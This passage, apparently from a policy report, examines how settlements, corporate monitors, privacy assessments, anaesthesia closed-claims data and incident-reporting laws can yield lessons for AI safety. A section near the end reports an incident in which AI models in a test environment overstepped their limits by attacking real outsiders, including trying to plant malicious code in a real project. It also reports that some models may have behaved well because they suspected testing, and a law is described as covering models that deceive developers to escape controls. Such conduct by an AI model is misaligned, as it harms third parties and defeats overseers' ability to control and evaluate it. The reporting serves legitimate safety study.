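Agencies can also seek admissions that fall short of a full confession. Winship and Robbennolt's *Admissions of Guilt in Civil Enforcement* distinguishes admitting facts from admitting a violation or an intention, and draws on psychological research about blame and apologies. In a 2017 summary of their work, they argue that explanation matters more than critics suggest, and that denial or silence will sometimes be a bad choice for the company. Victims often want to know what happened to them, and they can learn this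 from a factual account even if the company doesn't accept legal responsibility. It is less clear that the public distinguishes a company's formal admission of facts from an agency's detailed allegations.

Companies may also agree to more facts if they can limit how others use them. In eight of the 96 SEC settlements, including those with Goldman Sachs and State Street, the company made its admissions solely for proceedings involving the SEC. This restriction is meant to protect the company in other lawsuits, but anyone can still read the facts. For an AI developer facing hundreds of claims, such a restriction could make it less risky to agree to a technical account of a failure. Engineers elsewhere could still learn from the account, since they don't need to use it in court, but later claimants might have to prove the same facts again.

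## What monitors and auditors find, and who sees it

A statement of facts describes what went wrong before a settlement. The last of the five questions in the test for usable safety knowledge is whether the company then fixed the problem, and answering it requires someone to keep checking after the settlement is signed. Under some settlements, an outsider does this, often for several years. These outsiders see far more of a company than a journalist or competitor can, but the public rarely sees all their findings.

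### How a monitorship works

Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, set out how monitorships work in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which he headed:

1. Prosecutors conclude that the company needs a monitor, and the head of the division has to agree.
2. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. No candidate may have worked for the company in the past two years, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards.
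3. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a committee of officials. If none is good enough, they ask for other names.
4. The monitor gives the company and the division a work plan and a budget. The company pays, but the division has to approve the cost of each phase.
5. The monitor examines the company's controls, recommends changes and reports on progress. The monitor, the company and the prosecutors meet at least twice a year.

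The settlement defines how much the monitor can see. Typically the company must give the monitor access to its records, premises and staff, but may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

The monitor's reports go to both the company and the government, which *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* calls a "split allegiance". A monitor who wants more of this work has to stay acceptable to both, because companies are unlikely to nominate someone known for sprawling investigations and prosecutors are unlikely to approve someone known for missing problems.

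In Jenner & Block's *The Guide to Monitorships*, Perrelli, who monitored Citigroup, writes that a final report can cover how far the company has come and what it still has to do. Such a report on one AI developer would be useful to another, but competitors don't normally receive it.

### Monitors and assessors

FTC consent orders on privacy often require an assessor, who may only have to check whether the company's statements about its own controls are true. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, while an assessment certifies that it meets a standard the company chose.

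Suppose the developer of the dosing chatbot says it has a process for reviewing children's doses. An assessor could confirm that the process exists by reading the policy, interviewing the person in charge and looking at the minutes of review meetings, but this would not show whether it works. A monitor with a broad mandate could test that by entering 1,000 children's records that omit weight and counting how often the chatbot recommends an adult dose.

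Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, relays a similar example about passwords. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up access with a weak one. Gray also quotes a security specialist who compares one such certificate to an award for "a high-jump over a bar of their own design".

Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, studied the assessments of Google and of TRENDnet, which makes internet-connected cameras. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argues that many policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, which lets the FTC and the companies present them as strong oversight. He says agencies depend on assessments because a fine would have to reach nine figures to change a dominant platform's behaviour, and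 consumer agencies generally lack the authority or the political will to impose one that large. They monitor the company instead, and because privacy failures are hard to observe, they hand the work to accounting and security firms.

### Why Facebook passed

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC allegations, including one that it had let outside developers obtain information that users had restricted to a limited audience. The consent order barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected privacy and required it to set up a comprehensive privacy programme. An outside firm had to review the programme every two years for 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

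Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls, the Daily Herald reported. PwC concluded that, in the two years to February 2017, the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

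The privacy group EPIC (2018) pointed out that by the time PwC wrote this, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015. Much of it may have happened before the period PwC was reviewing. But the FTC later alleged that Facebook kept sharing data about app users' friends with some developers until at least June 2018, which would mean the underlying practice continued throughout the two years for which PwC approved the controls.

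The assessment's design could produce this result even if PwC did everything the order required. Facebook's programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to Facebook's (2015) letter to the FTC. Facebook's management wrote the assertions, and PwC tested the controls. The FTC alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them access to users' data and only made them agree to its policies. If the control was that every developer had to accept those policies, it may have worked as designed and passed PwC's test.

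Gray argues that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something the company overlooked or didn't adequately disclose, not from deliberate wrongdoing. An assessor who starts from management's list will rarely find a problem that management left off it.

PwC also answered to Facebook. When the FTC asked in 2015 whether the assessment had covered companies Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left the company to forward it. PwC said it had left out acquired businesses that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls, because the order covered only Facebook's programme.

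Google's assessments had similar problems. Gray found that they covered just seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The first assessment covered the period of the Safari cookies case, but its public version doesn't mention the case.

Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have tested more than she could see. But when Ireland's data protection regulator reviewed Facebook in 2011 and 2012, using its own list of what to check, it required 45 specific changes.

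### What a stricter assessor found

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking the 2012 order. That was about 33 days of its 2018 revenue, a far heavier penalty than Google's, which equaled five hours of revenue.

The settlement also came with a new order that requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and no longer primarily on what management says. The FTC can approve or remove assessors, and Facebook may not mislead them.

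Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that the Facebook settlement did little about the cause of the violations. He thought they resulted directly from the company's behavioural advertising, which earns money by tracking what users do. Even a good assessor can only report on a privacy programme, not change how the company makes its money.

Protiviti, the consulting firm that Facebook proposed and the government approved, wrote more than 230 pages on the new programme's first six months. It found that the main elements were in place, but that gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work". Facebook had rebuilt its programme between PwC's assessment and Protiviti's, so their conclusions can't be used to compare the two methods directly. Still, a firm that has to do its own testing is more likely to find gaps than one that checks management's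 assertions.

Facebook (2021) told the FTC in a letter accompanying the report that Protiviti's work confirmed a "watershed moment" at the company, and that the company had expected to need improvements. Two years later the FTC relied on the same findings to allege that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to establish an effective programme. Outsiders can't judge which reading is fairer, because the FTC blacked out nearly all the specific problems in the public version of its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The order cites more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs, in a separate document, about the gaps, and the FTC did not release that document, according to *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023).

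The redacted assessment shows that Protiviti found problems in how Meta handled outside developers, the area that had led to the $5 billion penalty, but not what those problems were. In MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Meta defended the redactions, saying that the FTC had decided on them with input from Meta and the assessor, and that the law protects confidential commercial information.

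The FTC did describe another alleged failure in useful detail, though it did not credit Protiviti with finding it. Facebook had told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. But when a child started a group chat on an Android device by selecting several contacts at once, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to chat with each other. Any developer of a children's chat service can test for this flaw. The explanation takes a few sentences and reveals no obvious trade secret, so at least some technical findings can be made public without harming the company's business.

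Meta disputes the FTC's allegations and has gone to court to stop the agency from reopening the order. The case was still going in April 2026, when the government opposed Meta's renewed request, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Meta's experience may make other companies more nervous about a thorough assessment. The FTC used Protiviti's findings to build a new case and proposed to ban Meta from releasing new products or features until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A company that could face such a ban has good reason to want an undemanding assessor.

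### The fight over HSBC's report

The British bank HSBC signed a $1.9 billion DPA in 2012 over its weak controls against money laundering. Its monitor, Michael Cherkasky, wrote a report of about 1,000 pages. In April 2015, the judge overseeing the case, John Gleeson, had the government file the report under seal (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). That December, a member of the public wrote to ask for a copy.

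According to UVA Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*, the letter came from Hubert Dean Moore, a mortgage customer in Pennsylvania who wanted to know whether HSBC still had problems. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version of the monitor's report. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Denies Public Access to Monitors Reports* explains that he considered the report relevant to his supervision of the agreement and to how the case would end.

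HSBC and the government both objected to publication. According to Quimbee's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A. and HSBC Holdings PLC*, they were concerned that the report contained sensitive information about employees, described processes that criminals could exploit, and discussed the bank's activities in foreign countries. Root, in *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, adds the more general argument that employees speak more frankly to a monitor if their words won't become public. Supporters of publication reply that outside readers provide an extra check on whether the company is improving. Garrett (2016), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Brandon L. Garrett in Support of Appellee*, argued in support of Moore that the monitorship raised issues of great public importance.

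The worry about criminals is strongest for details of weaknesses that the bank hasn't yet fixed. A list of transactions that its software fails to screen would help money launderers, just as a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards would help people misuse it. Redactions can remove such details, and a court or agency could release them once the company has fixed the weaknesses. Redactions do less to encourage candour, because employees have to decide what to tell the monitor before anyone knows what will stay hidden. Despite the secrecy, the public knew something of HSBC's troubles, because the bank itself had disclosed that the monitor had found serious and continuing problems, though its disclosures were no substitute for the full report.

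An appeals court reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017. It held that the report was not a judicial document because it was "not now relevant to the performance of the judicial function". It also held that Gleeson had intruded on prosecutors' work by claiming a general power to supervise how the government carried out the DPA (Justia, *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, 2017).

The court therefore based its decision on the role of judges, not on whether publication would do more good than harm. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* reports that Judge Pooler, in a concurring opinion, called on Congress to give courts explicit power to supervise these agreements. Without such a law, the surest way to get a monitor's findings published is to write publication into the settlement.

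### Reports meant for the public

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal fragments at people in the car. In 2015 it accepted a monitor as part of a consent order with NHTSA. The monitor, John Buretta, published a report in November 2017 on the recalls, which covered tens of millions of inflators. The report showed that repair rates varied widely between carmakers. It also described ways to reach owners who ignore a recall letter, such as repeated calls and texts or home visits.

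Any carmaker running a recall could use this advice. The repair rates also partly answer the fifth question, since they show how many of the dangerous inflators carmakers had replaced, though not whether the replacements were safe. But the best explanation of the cause came instead from researchers working for a group of carmakers. They reported in 2016 that the inflators let in moisture and contained no drying agent, so years of humidity and changing temperatures degraded the ammonium nitrate that inflated the airbag.

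Volkswagen's settlements over its cheating on diesel emissions tests called for two sets of reports. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, wrote confidential reports for prosecutors as the company's monitor and public annual reports as its auditor under a civil order. The public reports let people follow whether Volkswagen was meeting the order's requirements, such as keeping the staff who test emissions for certification separate from those who develop the cars. An AI settlement could likewise make test results public and keep interviews confidential.

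### Publishing the outcome

*Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes*, a *Harvard Law Review* article by Root (now writing as Veronica Root Martinez), proposes a way to make those outcomes more transparent, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). A public account can be much shorter than the monitor's full report and needn't repeat what any employee said. For an AI developer, it might give the system's error rate before and after the monitorship, explain how the monitor measured it, and list the recommendations the company carried out.

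This would weaken the objection about candour but not remove it. A company that knows the result will be public has more reason to dispute the monitor's wording, and its employees may still worry that a bad result will be traced to them.

Another difficulty is that monitorships vary widely. In earlier work, Martinez herself argued against one-size-fits-all rules on transparency and confidentiality, according to a review by Smith. A standard form designed for bribery cases might record how many employees had completed their training, which is little evidence of whether a chatbot is safe. A report of an outcome can also be too brief to learn from. If a monitor reports only that dangerous answers fell from 2% to 0.1%, competitors know that a fix exists but not what it was.

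### Fewer monitors since 2025

Galeotti's memo also makes monitors harder to justify. Prosecutors must consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects US interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how good the company's existing compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself. The memo's examples of serious crimes include sanctions evasion, foreign bribery and healthcare fraud. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include false reports to safety regulators, the crime Cruise admitted.

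The memo also requires prosecutors to cap the monitor's hourly rates and keep the total cost in proportion to the severity of the crime and the company's profits, size and risk. This could be a problem at an AI start-up that makes no profit, because testing a model thoroughly may cost about as much for a small company as for a large one.

Galeotti argues that company leaders have a powerful incentive to behave even without a monitor, because they must personally certify, under penalty of law, that their compliance programme is effective. The threat of prosecution may well make them careful, but they can still sincerely certify a programme that misses the main danger. PwC's assessment of Facebook rested on this kind of evidence from management.

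The department also began reviewing whether each existing monitorship was still necessary, according to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier*. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that within about six months the department had ended some early and kept others.

It is hard to say whether fewer monitors will mean more reoffending. Gallo and colleagues found that companies improved under monitors, but the improvement didn't last after the monitors left. That would be consistent with monitors restraining companies without reforming them.

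Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, warns that monitorships may become "costly symbols of accountability" unless regulators, courts and scholars develop clearer standards and meaningful measures of whether behaviour has changed. Martinez also suggests that monitors may need teams of lawyers and people who understand the industry. At an AI company, the team would have to include engineers who can test the model themselves, because a lawyer can confirm that every test report is signed without knowing whether the tests were adequate.

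## Safety lessons drawn from claims and incident reports

A monitor studies one company at a time, and other companies seldom see the results. American anaesthetists learned from thousands of legal claims against hundreds of hospitals and doctors, without waiting for a court or agency to publish anything.

### How anaesthetists used malpractice claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were 3% of the doctors that US malpractice insurers covered but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums rose sharply. In 1984 the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists started several safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project. The project's director, Frederick Cheney, described its method in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999).

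Serious anaesthetic injuries are so rare that even a study of several hospitals would find few of them, but insurers had files on injuries from all over the country. A closed claim is one that has ended, whether by settlement, verdict or withdrawal. Its file typically contains the medical records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the amount paid. The project turned these files into data as follows:

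1. Insurers let volunteers, all practising anaesthetists, read closed files at the insurers' offices.
2. The volunteers recorded each case on a standard form with detailed instructions. They judged what had caused the injury and whether the care was appropriate.
3. The project's staff checked the forms. If an investigator questioned a volunteer's judgement, a second investigator reviewed the claim, and three of them settled any remaining disagreement.
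4. The project stored each claim without the names of the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, so nobody could match an entry to its file.
5. When a pattern emerged, the investigators submitted a paper on it to a peer-reviewed journal.

By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations. The participating insurers covered about 14,500 of the 23,000 or so anaesthetists practising in the United States.

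In 14 of the first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient had gone into sudden cardiac arrest under spinal anaesthesia. The staff had managed every arrest appropriately, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. A hospital with one such case could easily have blamed bad luck. After comparing all 14, the investigators suspected that the anaesthetic had blocked the nerves that keep blood vessels tight, so chest compressions pushed too little blood to the brain. They recommended giving adrenaline early, and later reports from other doctors supported this.

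The most common events leading to injury were breathing problems: inadequate ventilation, a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and difficulty inserting the tube. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, can reveal the first two problems before they cause harm. Exhaled carbon dioxide is almost absent if the tube is in the gullet. The society's standards committee considered the findings when it wrote standards requiring oximeters during surgery and recovery, and carbon dioxide measurements to check the tube's position. The claims on difficult intubation led to a separate practice guideline.

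*Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery*, a later study using the same database, examined claims about the equipment that supplies gas to patients. Reviewers judged that checking the machine before anaesthesia could have prevented 35% of the claims.

### How much credit the claims deserve

Death and brain damage made up 56% of the claims from the 1970s but only 31% of those from the early 1990s. This drop alone doesn't show that the new standards prevented deaths, because the share also falls if minor claims increase. For example, if severe claims stay at 56 while minor ones rise from 44 to 125, the severe share falls from 56% to 31%. Cheney acknowledges this problem but points out that anaesthetists' premiums also fell significantly, which suggests that severe injuries became less common. APSF (2001), a foundation for anaesthesia safety, adds that the typical payment, adjusted for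 inflation, fell over three decades.

The types of injury offer a better clue. The monitors should help with inadequate ventilation and misplaced tubes but not with difficult intubation. Severe claims from inadequate ventilation fell, and those from misplaced tubes fell less, while those from difficult intubation stayed about the same, as one would expect if the monitors worked. But Cheney accepts that closed claims can suggest a cause but can't prove it. Over the same period, the share of severe claims due to heart and circulation problems rose from 13% to 25%, perhaps because better monitoring improved the diagnosis or because lawyers changed their strategies.

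Experiments haven't settled whether pulse oximetry prevents deaths and complications. In 1993 Møller and colleagues published a randomised trial of it with 20,802 patients. Staff with oximeters detected far more cases of low oxygen, but the trial did not show a reduction in deaths or complications after surgery. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial of this size could miss a worthwhile benefit.

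Even if the monitors saved lives, anaesthetists might have adopted them without the project. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists other influences, including research by Jeffrey Cooper in the 1970s, guidelines from Harvard's hospitals, better devices and a 1982 television documentary about deaths under anaesthesia. Cheney claims only that the project's data were the sole substantial national evidence for the standards at the time, not that the standards depended on the project. The project probably helped anaesthetists agree on what to monitor, but nobody can say how many deaths that prevented.

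The database also can't be used to work out how often something fails, because nobody knows how many anaesthetics the insured doctors gave. It records only claims, so it leaves out injured patients who never claim and includes some people with no apparent injury.

The investigators dealt with the first problem by starting a registry. Their claims data on children included many cardiac arrests with no clear mechanism, so from 1994 they asked hospitals to report every such arrest and the number of anaesthetics given, which let them measure how often the arrests happened. From 1994 to 1997, 63 institutions reported nearly 300 arrests in more than a million anaesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000.

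Claims also arrive slowly, with an injury usually taking about five years to reach the database. That delay is tolerable for anaesthesia because spinal injections change little in five years, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Anonymity would also be harder to achieve, because the US has thousands of hospitals but only a few large chatbot developers, and a detailed description of a product could identify the company. However, a developer that keeps records of conversations can supply the total needed to calculate a rate of harm, which the anaesthetists lacked.

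### Whether defendants learn from their own lawsuits

Companies may have less need to share claims across an industry if each already learns from the claims against it. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz, who has studied whether organisations do this, argues in *Introspection Through Litigation* (2015) that a lawsuit can teach a defendant about its own behaviour, for example through a complaint that describes misconduct managers had never heard about.

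Schwartz became interested in the subject in the early 2000s, while working as a lawyer on a class action against New York's Department of Corrections. The officers did not know how many times they had been sued, according to WKMS (2023), a US public radio station. Schwartz said that information from lawsuits often circulates among the city's lawyers without reaching the department whose conduct is at issue.

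In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz used documents and interviews to test the common assumption among judges and scholars that officials know enough about lawsuits against their officers to weigh the cost of misconduct. The officials rarely knew enough. Some police departments systematically ignored the information, and technical problems hindered others. This is a problem for deterrence as well as for learning. A company can pay every settlement and still not change its behaviour if the people who could change it never see the cost or the evidence.

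A few police departments do study their lawsuits. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes how they deal with the flaws in this evidence. Lawsuits cover only a small number of incidents, each side presents the facts that help it, and a case may end years after the event. These departments collected information at every stage of a case instead of waiting for the outcome, compared it with other sources such as internal records, and had independent auditors look for patterns. An AI company could do the same by sending each complaint to its engineers when it arrives and checking whether its logs contain similar conversations.

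Hospitals appear to learn more from lawsuits than the police do. For the 2013 article *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who manage risk, claims and quality in US hospitals. Over 95% of the hospitals used information from lawsuits in their work on patient safety. Schwartz also found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits, which many doctors and policymakers had argued makes hospitals hide their mistakes.

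Respondents were describing their own work and may have overstated its effectiveness, and using a lawsuit in a safety meeting doesn't prove that patients became safer. Still, the contrast with the police is large. One likely reason is that hospitals already employ people to investigate errors, who can use the information.

### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's engineers had failed for years to explain the switch fault behind the company's 2015 deferred prosecution agreement before a lawsuit uncovered it. A weak switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags.

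A Georgia family sued GM after their daughter died in a Cobalt in 2010. An engineer working for them compared switches from cars of different ages and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling the cars the following February.

GM signed a consent order with NHTSA in May 2014. It admitted that it had failed to report the defect within five working days, as the law required, and paid a $35 million fine, the maximum at the time. The order also required GM to give the agency the results of an internal investigation by Anton Valukas, a lawyer whose firm GM had hired. A redacted version of his report became public in June.

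Valukas explained the causes in far more detail than the order did. In 2002 a GM engineer approved the switch although it turned more easily than the specification allowed. When drivers and test staff reported that cars were stalling, GM's engineers classed the stalling as a customer convenience problem. They didn't realise that the airbags would fail too, even though a state trooper had suggested the connection in a 2007 crash report in GM's files. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch under the old part number. Investigators at GM later couldn't understand why newer cars didn't have the problem, because their records showed the same part number for both switches.

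Any manufacturer can use these findings by forbidding engineers to change a part without changing its number, and by asking what else stops working when the engine stalls. An AI developer would repeat the part-number problem if it changed a model but kept its name, because investigators couldn't tell which version gave a dangerous answer.

The investigation also showed why the information had not reached the right people. Valukas described committees that passed the problem to one another without anyone taking responsibility. NHTSA separately disclosed a 2008 training presentation in which GM advised its staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A company may discourage plain descriptions of faults because it fears that plaintiffs will read them, but doing so makes the faults harder for its own engineers to find.

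Legal claims again added information about how many people the switch killed. GM had linked 15 deaths to the defect, but the compensation fund it set up eventually accepted claims for 124. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the fund didn't require as much certainty about the cause as an engineer might.

The consent order is partly responsible for this, since it required GM to hand over the investigation. But intense pressure from Congress and the press had led GM to commission the investigation before it signed the order. A less notorious failure might not have produced such a report.

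### Crash reports that do not wait for a settlement

Regulators can also collect facts about failures without first accusing anyone. Since 2021, NHTSA has done this through a standing order to named makers and operators of automated vehicles. Cruise filed its crash reports under this order. Companies must file these reports regardless of who was at fault, even if they have not verified the facts, and a lawsuit or news story counts as notice of a crash.

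In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the five-day limit covers crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, it also covers crashes in which a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports, though some minor ones are exempt. The agency considered comments on the reporting order in May 2026 and kept it unchanged, but plans to make it a permanent regulation.

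The public can download data on individual crashes, including the company, model, month, road conditions and what the vehicle hit. But as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Another developer would need these three fields to work out what had failed.

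The data also can't be used to calculate crash rates, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more crashes than a competitor may simply have driven more miles. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will also look less safe, because it will learn of crashes that a competitor never hears about.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that helps investigators decide where to look, not as a source of engineering lessons. It says the reports have informed numerous investigations. It rejected a request to add near misses, in which the vehicle hits nothing, because of the extra work for companies. That choice keeps the reports manageable, but near misses are far more common than crashes and could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

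The system also depends on honest reporting, as Cruise's false report showed. A company explains what happened in the written account, which is also the field it can most easily slant.

### New duties to report AI incidents

Lawmakers have begun to apply the same idea to general-purpose AI. The table compares the vehicle order with three newer laws as they stand in late 2026.

| Rule | What companies report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
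|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Crashes of automated vehicles and some with driver assistance | NHTSA | Five days, or monthly for less serious crashes | Data on each crash, with some fields withheld |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No general duty to publish the reports |
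| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports from that office |

The EU duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Act has a separate reporting duty, which takes effect later, for high-risk systems such as AI in medical devices or recruitment. The request for "possible corrective measures" is promising because it covers the fourth answer in the test for usable safety knowledge, but the answer goes to officials who must protect confidential information.

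Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes the companies' names.

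From such a summary, a developer might learn that the state received 12 reports, four of them about stolen model weights (the numerical settings that make up a trained model), but probably not how the thieves got in. The Closed Claims Project also removed names, but it kept the sequence of events and the likely cause of each injury, and doctors learned from those details.

The legal definitions of a reportable incident leave out most of the failures in the AI settlements. The California law would not normally cover an inaccurate hospital summary that a nurse corrects, a wrongly flagged student essay or a false match in a pharmacy. Lawmakers have reason to start with catastrophes, since a duty to report every wrong answer would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. But catastrophes are rare, so they provide few cases to compare. Anaesthetists solved the same problem by collecting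 claims from across the country.

### Two reports on a test that went wrong

The fullest recent account of an AI failure came from organisations that published it voluntarily. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network when some of the models instead acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

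UK AISI disclosed the cybertesting incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Models took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, nine of them by Mythos 5 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

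Those figures apply only to unusual conditions, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The true rate for a fresh run could therefore differ a good deal from 21%, and the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the causes. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarises a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the summary of earlier work that the model relied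 on, then let the model continue. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

They then asked the model directly about the same situations. With enough of the added evidence, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked. Other developers can learn from this that questioning a model about its limits is a poor substitute for watching what it does during a long task.

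To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and two models never did. These tests covered several companies' models under the same conditions, whereas a settlement describes the conduct of the company that signs it.

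The institute suspects that its own mistakes were among the causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and the monitoring wasn't designed to catch this behaviour as it happened. But the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed, so Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at its reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and the errors they identified always favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but call their evidence indirect because they didn't have the training details.

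Judged by the five questions, the reports do much better than any of the AI settlements:

- **What failed?** Yes, with a sequence of events and excerpts from the model's reasoning.
- **What was the cause?** Partly. The replays rule out a simple lack of information, but the role of training is a hypothesis.
- **How often did it fail?** Yes, for the original runs and the simulated scenarios, though not for ordinary use.
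- **What changed?** Yes for the testing. The institute is restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that tasks have a permitted solution.
- **What evidence is there that it worked?** Only partial evidence, from newer models.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 attempted to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of the simulated runs, and its Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic may have fixed the problem. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and they might have behaved well only for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Readers can at least see the disagreement and the data behind it, which a negotiated statement of facts would probably have obscured.

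The two organisations also handled confidential material by letting a few researchers at each read the full records while a larger group worked from redacted versions. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is to conduct its own review.

A company facing lawsuits can't be counted on to be as open. The institute is a public body whose purpose is to find such behaviour, and because the attack failed, there were no injured people with claims for millions of dollars. The new laws probably wouldn't have required these reports, because the incident caused no death or injury and the model tried to deceive an outside maintainer, not its developer.

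## Settlement terms that would produce usable safety knowledge for AI

A settlement can require a company to publish test results it would otherwise keep private. The most demanding recent example is Meta's August 2026 settlement with nearly every US state. It concerns teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but it provides for much closer checking than any of the AI settlements.

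### Meta's settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed features to keep children and teenagers on its platforms, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled in its second week. They had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on every side, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). The judge approved the deal on 26 August, the day it became public, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports.

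Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and separately more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The combined maximum, about $18 billion, is roughly 33 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Facebook's 2019 penalty was about the same share of revenue, but this time the company has ten years to pay.

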